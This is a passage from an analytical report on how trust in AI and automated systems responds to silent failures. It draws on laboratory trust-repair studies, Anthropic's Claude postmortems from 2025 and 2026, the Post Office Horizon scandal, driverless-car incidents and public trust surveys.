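The explanation did little to prevent the initial fall, but trust recovered almost completely over the rest of the game. A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed less benefit. Trust fell by 6.4 points with the short message and by 5.8 with the explanation. Webb and colleagues point out that only the 6.4-point fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are too similar to show that the explanation made a difference.

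The robot in this game also had a good reason for what it did, so an explanation gives people new evidence in its favour. A company that discovers 40 wrong refunds may have to explain that its agent misread the policy, which is evidence against the agent. The two explanations shouldn't have the same effect on trust.

Apologies have a smaller effect. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of the lost trust in the task of delivering materials and 38% in the task of gathering information. The recovery came mostly from ratings of how the robot communicated, and less from ratings of its competence. Every participant seems to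 have received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one.

In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, people trusted the robot more after it misplaced or dropped a piece if it acknowledged the problem. A vague admission that "something might have gone wrong" worked nearly as well as a specific explanation followed by a correction. Acknowledging a freeze made no significant difference to trust, and many participants had taken the freeze for normal processing time. Silence reduced trust mainly when people could already see the failure. Admitting an error that nobody has noticed reveals it, so a company that looks only at trust ratings has an incentive to keep quiet.

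Attempts to repair trust work less well when failures are repeated. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Esterwood and Robert that tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations over several failures. None of the four restored trust to its original level, though the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, Nesset and others found that trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had said nothing.

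*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) criticises research on trust repair for lacking a coherent theory. The timing of trust measurements, the number of repair attempts and people's workload all vary between studies, so it is hard to tell why a strategy works in one experiment and fails in another.

Improving a system gives people a better reason to trust it again than an apology or other well-chosen message does. In *Algorithm Correction Appreciation* (Sun, 2020), a conference poster, 476 people predicted the incomes of ten Americans and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm make errors put them off, although it predicted better than they did. Their trust returned when both they and the algorithm could learn from errors. This was a single short experiment.

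### Does trust need an explanation?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues, against the common view, that people can reasonably trust an autonomous system before they understand it. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they use lithium to treat bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both because experience and testing had shown that the drugs worked.

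London also points out that medical explanations have often been wrong. A treatment based on a convincing theory of a disease can still be useless or harmful, which is why medicine relies on trials. By the same reasoning, a hospital should prefer an accurate system that nobody can explain to a less accurate one that people understand, provided that someone has carefully tested the accuracy for the intended use.

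The main reply is that the test misses silent failures. The refund agent, for example, was right 95% of the time but seemed right 99% of the time because most of its errors stayed hidden. The observed error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people notice, so a company that doesn't know this share can't work out the true rate from its records, however long they are.

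Clinical trials are designed to avoid this problem. Researchers decide in advance which outcomes to measure, then compare those outcomes between patients who received the drug and patients who didn't. A company that judges its refund agent by counting complaints is more like a doctor who judges a treatment by how few patients come back. It is likely to miss overpayments, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

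This reply supports explanations less than it may seem to. A company with a poor measure of an agent's errors can fix that directly by having someone check a random sample of finished jobs against the right answers, without relying on the agent's reports. With a large enough sample, the company could learn the agent's error rate without knowing why it makes any particular decision. An explanation could not replace the sample, because the students in the camouflage experiments trusted an aid more once they knew why it might err, whether or not it was reliable.

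Explanations are useful when a system can be right for the wrong reason. Someone checking only the answers could have missed the fault in the database query that grouped customers by the wrong region, but someone who read the query could have found it before it caused an error. Evidence from past cases also becomes outdated sooner for an agent than for a drug, because an agent's instructions, tools and underlying model may change within weeks, while a drug's chemistry stays the same from one patient to the next.

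London's argument is strongest where somebody measures outcomes independently and the system and its work stay much the same. It is weaker where a good record means only that nobody has noticed a problem, because then, with or without an explanation, the company doesn't have enough reason to trust the system.

### From laboratory tasks to agents

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and many participants were students with little at stake. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the laboratory participants made 40 decisions in about nine minutes. Participants in these experiments also usually made the final decision or watched the robot work, whereas an agent acts without approval, often on many cases at once. The sizes of the gains and losses in trust are unlikely to be the same for agents, and the speed of recovery may also differ.

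A study of railway signalling suggests that trust can depend on different things outside the laboratory. Researchers observed experienced signallers in four British control centres who used a system that sets train routes automatically. Laboratory studies have consistently found that reliability and competence influence trust most, but among the signallers the strongest factor was how well they understood the automation. One possible reason is that railway safety equipment already has to be very reliable, so differences in understanding matter more.

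The signallers also rarely switched the automation off entirely. They set particular routes themselves and left the rest to the system. Staff who work with agents may respond to errors in the same way, for example by handling refunds on opened goods themselves and leaving the others to the agent. Researchers who offer participants only a choice between the human and the machine would miss this, and could mistake a sensible division of work for a loss of trust.

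Some general patterns probably carry over to silent failures. Failures that people noticed reduced trust more than successes raised it in several kinds of task, including the picture test and simulated plants. An error also probably can't reduce trust before anyone knows about it. The evidence is weakest on late discovery, because people in these experiments either learned of failures one at a time, soon after they happened, or had to judge for themselves whether the system had failed. A closer test would have people run an agent for several weeks, show them all its silent errors at once, and then measure their trust and how much of its work they check.

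## Whether organisations and the public lose trust: three cases and the surveys

In the real failures, unlike in most of the laboratory experiments, errors ran for weeks or years before anyone explained them. But nobody measured trust at regular intervals while they happened, so the evidence consists of complaints, cancellations, lawsuits and decisions to keep or drop a system.

### Claude in the summer of 2025

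Three faults in the computer systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how they arose:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. A Thai word could appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code.
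- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that picks each token and removed a workaround from December 2024, believing they had fixed its cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It corrected the second fault after eight days and the third in stages from 4 September.

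Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its checks included benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a task could still succeed, and partly because the benchmark scores were noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not see evidence that would have helped them.

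The first fault affected users unevenly, which made their complaints hard to interpret. Routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 requests, and 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong server. If this happens at random, about 550 users have at least one request misrouted, and most of those have only one or two, which they could dismiss as bad luck. If routing is completely sticky, eight users have every request misrouted and the other 992 notice nothing. The real fault fell between these two cases. About 30% of people using the coding agent Claude Code had at least one message misrouted, and some had many.

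Anthropic explained the faults in stages. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that on 12 September the company added another model to the list of those affected and said it had identified the root causes. It published the full postmortem on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. Even then, engineers could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

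Some users had accused Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose to save money. The software developer Willison (2025) recorded the company's denial in early September. He noted that the trouble coincided with the release of GPT-5, which he considered a serious competitor for writing code. Users had no direct way to test the denial, because a cheaper model and a faulty server can produce similar symptoms. The postmortem gave them dates, causes and the shares of traffic affected, which they could use to judge the denial. Willison welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered. Neither source gives the number of customers who left.

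### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account after more than a month of complaints about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but slightly less capable work |
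| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | A bug kept clearing it, so the agent forgot why it had taken earlier steps |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

The first change was a product decision that Anthropic announced inside Claude Code, so it is a poor example of a silent failure. Still, many users kept the new default and may not have connected it with the weaker results.

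The second change comes much closer. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Engineers meant to clear the older reasoning once, to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, but a bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and sometimes chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the changed conversation no longer matched the copy stored for cheap reuse.

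The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is weak evidence of how many bugs such a review would normally catch, because it covers only one bug, in code that engineers already knew to be faulty.

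The third change was an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. A small test could easily miss a drop of this size. If an agent normally passes 80% of test tasks, engineers would need to run about 2,900 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%.

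In both years, the faults affected different users at different times, so from outside they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problem each time, and specific reports from users helped the company find it. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems. The 2026 faults were in the harness and did not affect the service that other companies use to reach the models directly, so tests of the models alone could have passed throughout. After these faults, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version, test every change to the instructions on each model, and release risky changes gradually.

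The reaction was harsher in 2026. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Users described feeling "gaslit", and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The company's full postmortem vindicated many of these users, and Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were grounded in real problems. Still, one user who thanked the company for the postmortem did not trust that it had resolved every issue.

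Many customers also continued to suspect that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes. The customers' suspicion and the company's explanation can both be true, because two of the three changes were attempts to reduce delays or computing costs, even if nobody intended to make the product worse.

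Outside measurements of the decline are hard to interpret. The head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, far more than the 3% in Anthropic's evaluation. The two figures measure different things, and Nolan does not describe TrustedSec's method. Veracode, another security company, found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with roughly 30% for OpenAI's models. But the figure for the older Opus 4.1 was 51%, so the result is not evidence of a sudden decline.

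Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time was $30 billion, more than three times its level at the end of 2025. Rapid growth can therefore coincide with complaints. But the figure covers the whole company, so a loss of experienced developers might not be visible in it, and it dates from before most customers could have reacted to the April account.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

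Horizon is conventional accounting software that doesn't use AI or choose its own actions, so it is not an autonomous system. It is still a useful comparison because it kept running while it showed shortfalls that postmasters, the managers of British post office branches, could not explain.

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had not happened. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system.

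Many of the faults were small and intermittent. The High Court (2019) describes one from 2010 that appeared when a postmaster closed an accounting period with an unresolved discrepancy. Horizon let the postmaster move the discrepancy to a separate account or cancel. If the postmaster cancelled, then moved to the next period in the same session, the discrepancy vanished from the branch's screen but remained in the central records. No message warned of the mismatch. The fault affected about 60 branches, mostly between August and October. One postmaster who reported a discrepancy of £109 had no way of knowing that a bug had caused it.

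Other faults lasted much longer. One, named after the Callendar Square branch, could appear when a postmaster moved cash between tills or other stocks within a branch. Callendar Square reported it in 2005, and a Fujitsu employee wrote the next year that the problem had been "around for years". The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) dates its effects from 2000 to 2010. The summary has 29 entries, though several concern problems that did not affect branch accounts.

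The High Court found that Horizon did not alert postmasters to its faults, and that some bugs went undiscovered for years. But the failures were only partly silent, because signs of error reached people who could have acted on them, through thousands of complaints and Fujitsu's own records. Those people often blamed the postmaster. Fujitsu staff sometimes ruled out user error in their notes and then closed the case under a misleading code.

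#### Why a small error rate was a poor defence

The Post Office argued that Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to cause losses in branches. According to the High Court, the claimants replied that even the small chance of error the Post Office admitted would probably produce the pattern they had seen.

Their argument works for two reasons. First, the later version of Horizon had to handle more than 25 million transactions a day, so an error in one transaction in ten million would still mean more than 900 errors a year. Second, people investigate the accounts that show shortfalls. In an invented example of a million monthly branch accounts, faulty software creates a false shortfall in 100 and theft creates a real one in another 100. The software is right in 99.99% of accounts but causes half of the shortfalls, so its average accuracy cannot show who is to blame for a particular shortfall.

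For the two versions of Horizon in use from 2000 to 2017, the High Court found a material risk that the system had caused a given shortfall in a branch's accounts. The judge rejected the suggestion by the Post Office's barrister that a postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money in those accounts through a Horizon fault.

#### Postmasters as a safeguard

The Post Office's expert witness listed 18 measures to protect Horizon from errors. One was people checking the data, including postmasters watching their own accounts. The High Court rejected this safeguard, because someone checking the figures would need to know there was a problem and which source of data to believe. A postmaster might recognise a transaction that appeared twice, but many other faults left no sign that a postmaster could recognise.

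A person reading the output of Wu's personal assistant caught most of its silent failures, but that person had built the system. A postmaster saw only one branch's figures, which the Post Office treated as correct, so Wu's case is limited evidence that someone in a postmaster's position would catch such failures.

The Post Office also issued transaction corrections, which changed a branch's accounts when they did not match other records. In many of the disputed years it issued more than 100,000. Of the corrections that postmasters challenged over transactions with the bank Santander, 77% stood. The expert took this as a sign that the process worked well, but the judge pointed out that about one in four of the challenged corrections had been wrong. Challenged corrections are more likely than others to contain mistakes, so that share does not apply to all corrections. Nobody can calculate the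 overall error rate, because the Post Office did not keep the figures.

Corrections to lottery sales are another example of a system's weakness that could look like carelessness. The lottery terminals in branches had no automatic link to Horizon until 2012. The judge saw the link as a repair to Horizon, not as a remedy for careless postmasters. Corrections fell from £22.8 million in 2007 to £4.5 million in 2011 and less than £1 million in 2012, so the link cannot explain the whole fall.

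#### What people could explain, and when

Horizon followed fixed instructions, and engineers could trace many of its faults, but the evidence was hard to get. The only record of which keys someone had pressed was in audit data held at Fujitsu. The Post Office had to request this data under a contract that set charges for such requests. The Post Office also had other data that postmasters could not see. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 entries from its log of known errors only after the 2019 trial had ended.

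Some Fujitsu staff could therefore explain particular faults years before the affected postmasters could. The High Court gave the first detailed public account in December 2019, about 20 years after the launch. The court could not say how many false shortfalls there had been, because neither company had kept adequate records.

The Post Office prosecuted postmasters in England and Wales between 2000 and 2013 based on Horizon's data. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry reports that courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that did not exist. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025.

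#### Who lost trust, and who kept using it

Postmasters lost trust in Horizon long before the Post Office admitted any problem. They formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 claimants later took the Post Office to court. The judge found "institutional obstinacy" in the Post Office's refusal to consider that Horizon might be at fault. Yet an internal document from 2015 had acknowledged a failure to be open and honest about problems, and in July 2016 the board heard that the Post Office's IT was not fit for purpose.

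The dispute also damaged trust in the people who had vouched for the software. In the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation* (2019), the judge expressed very grave concerns about the truthfulness of evidence Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases, and sent the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions. In the statement *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair concedes that the organisation did not listen to postmasters.

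Even so, every branch still used a version of Horizon when the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry reported in July 2025. In 2019, the expert witnesses agreed that the version then in use was relatively robust, but the inquiry has since heard evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters that may cast doubt on this. The inquiry has yet to publish its findings on who knew what, and when. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote in July that the remaining five volumes were some months away, and the inquiry had published only the first by mid-November.

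Trust in Horizon fell severely without a corresponding fall in use. Postmasters could not run a branch without the system, so their continued use of it did not show that they trusted it.

### School buses and driverless cars

Driverless cars make errors in public, where other people can record them. In September 2025, a car operated by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove around a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped to let children off. The bus had its lights flashing and its stop arm out, which means other traffic must wait. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after a media report.

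In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that cameras on school buses had recorded the company's cars passing the buses illegally 19 times since the school year began in August. No one was injured. Waymo's cars share their software, so the same mistake can recur across the fleet, unlike a mistake by a single human driver.

Waymo said the car in Atlanta had approached from an angle at which it could not see the lights or the stop arm. That may explain one incident, but not all of those in Austin. In December 2025 the company issued a software recall, which meant updating about 3,000 cars. Cameras in Austin recorded further violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

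The violations prompted official scrutiny, but passengers kept riding. Waymo provided more than 14 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total. Ridership may be a poor measure of public trust, because the people in danger were children getting on and off buses, who had not chosen to use the service.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, fared very differently after one serious crash. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). At first, Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. Staff tried to play the full video in meetings, but did not point out what the car had done after the first impact.

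California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned the next month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, citing the cost and growing competition.

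Cruise's incomplete account clearly caused some of the damage, because regulators penalised Cruise for it separately. But Cruise's car had also seriously injured someone, while Waymo's school bus violations had not. We can't tell from these two cases how regulators would have treated Cruise if it had described the whole crash on the first day.

### Failures missing from the record

These cases came to light because somebody could gather evidence that the operator lacked or ignored. Claude's users compared experiences online, postmasters organised, and school buses carried cameras. If a company runs one agent on its own invoices, there may be nobody outside the company who sees enough of the agent's work to recognise a pattern.

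Failures that stayed hidden are missing from the record, which biases estimates of how long silent failures last. Suppose half of all such failures come to light within a month and the other half never do. Every recorded failure would then have been discovered within a month. The most famous cases are those that caused outrage. If a company found 40 wrong refunds, corrected them and kept its customers' confidence, few people outside would hear about it. The cases show that errors like these can damage trust, but not how often.

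### What surveys ask

Surveys reach people who were not involved in a well-known failure, but the questions about trust vary between surveys. The table paraphrases the questions and gives results from four 2025 surveys, by the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG, the Pew Research Center, the programmers' website Stack Overflow, and the consultancy Capgemini.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
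|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | 48,340 people in 47 countries | How willing are you to trust AI, for example by relying on its output? | 46% willing |
| Pew | 5,023 American adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Stack Overflow | About 49,000 software developers in the full survey | How much do you trust the accuracy of AI tools? | 33% trust it, 46% distrust it |
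| Capgemini | 1,500 executives at large organisations | Do you trust fully autonomous AI agents? | 27% do, down from 43% a year earlier |

Only the Stack Overflow question is directly about accuracy. People may tell Pew they are concerned because they expect AI to work well enough to take their jobs. The Melbourne question combines trust with reliance. Stack Overflow's respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent all developers.

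Of the four results, Capgemini's is the closest measure of organisations' trust in agents, and it shows a large fall. But only 14% of the organisations had deployed agents beyond a pilot project, so many executives were judging a technology they had barely used. Their trust may have fallen because of bad experiences, news reports or a better understanding of what "fully autonomous" means. None of the four results identifies people who discovered a silent failure, so none can link lower trust to such failures. All four also predate the models in use in late 2026.

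### Using what one distrusts

AI use has grown despite these doubts. Nolan gives 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT in April 2026, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total that September, though the two counts may not cover the same products.

Some people use AI without trusting it, so the gap between trust and use can't be explained entirely by different people trusting AI and using it. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% must have used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Among Stack Overflow's developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% used or planned to use tools whose accuracy they distrusted.

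This can be a sensible choice. Suppose an assistant writes a usable draft 70% of the time. A good draft saves 30 minutes, an unnoticed bad one wastes an hour, and a check takes five minutes. A person who checks every draft and catches every bad one saves an average of 0.7 × 30 − 5 = 16 minutes per draft. If the checks catch only half of the bad drafts, the average saving falls to 7 minutes. Someone who never checks saves 3 minutes. All three have a reason to keep using the assistant, and a count of weekly users doesn't distinguish between them.

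Distrust protects people only if it changes what they do. In the Melbourne survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Some of them may have been doing tasks where an error hardly mattered. The others could have missed errors that did matter, whether or not they trusted the system.

Whether distrust reduces use also depends on what alternatives people have. A developer unhappy with Claude Code could switch to a rival such as OpenAI's Codex, which had 4 million active users in April 2026. A postmaster had no alternative, and a company that has let its refund staff go may not have one either.
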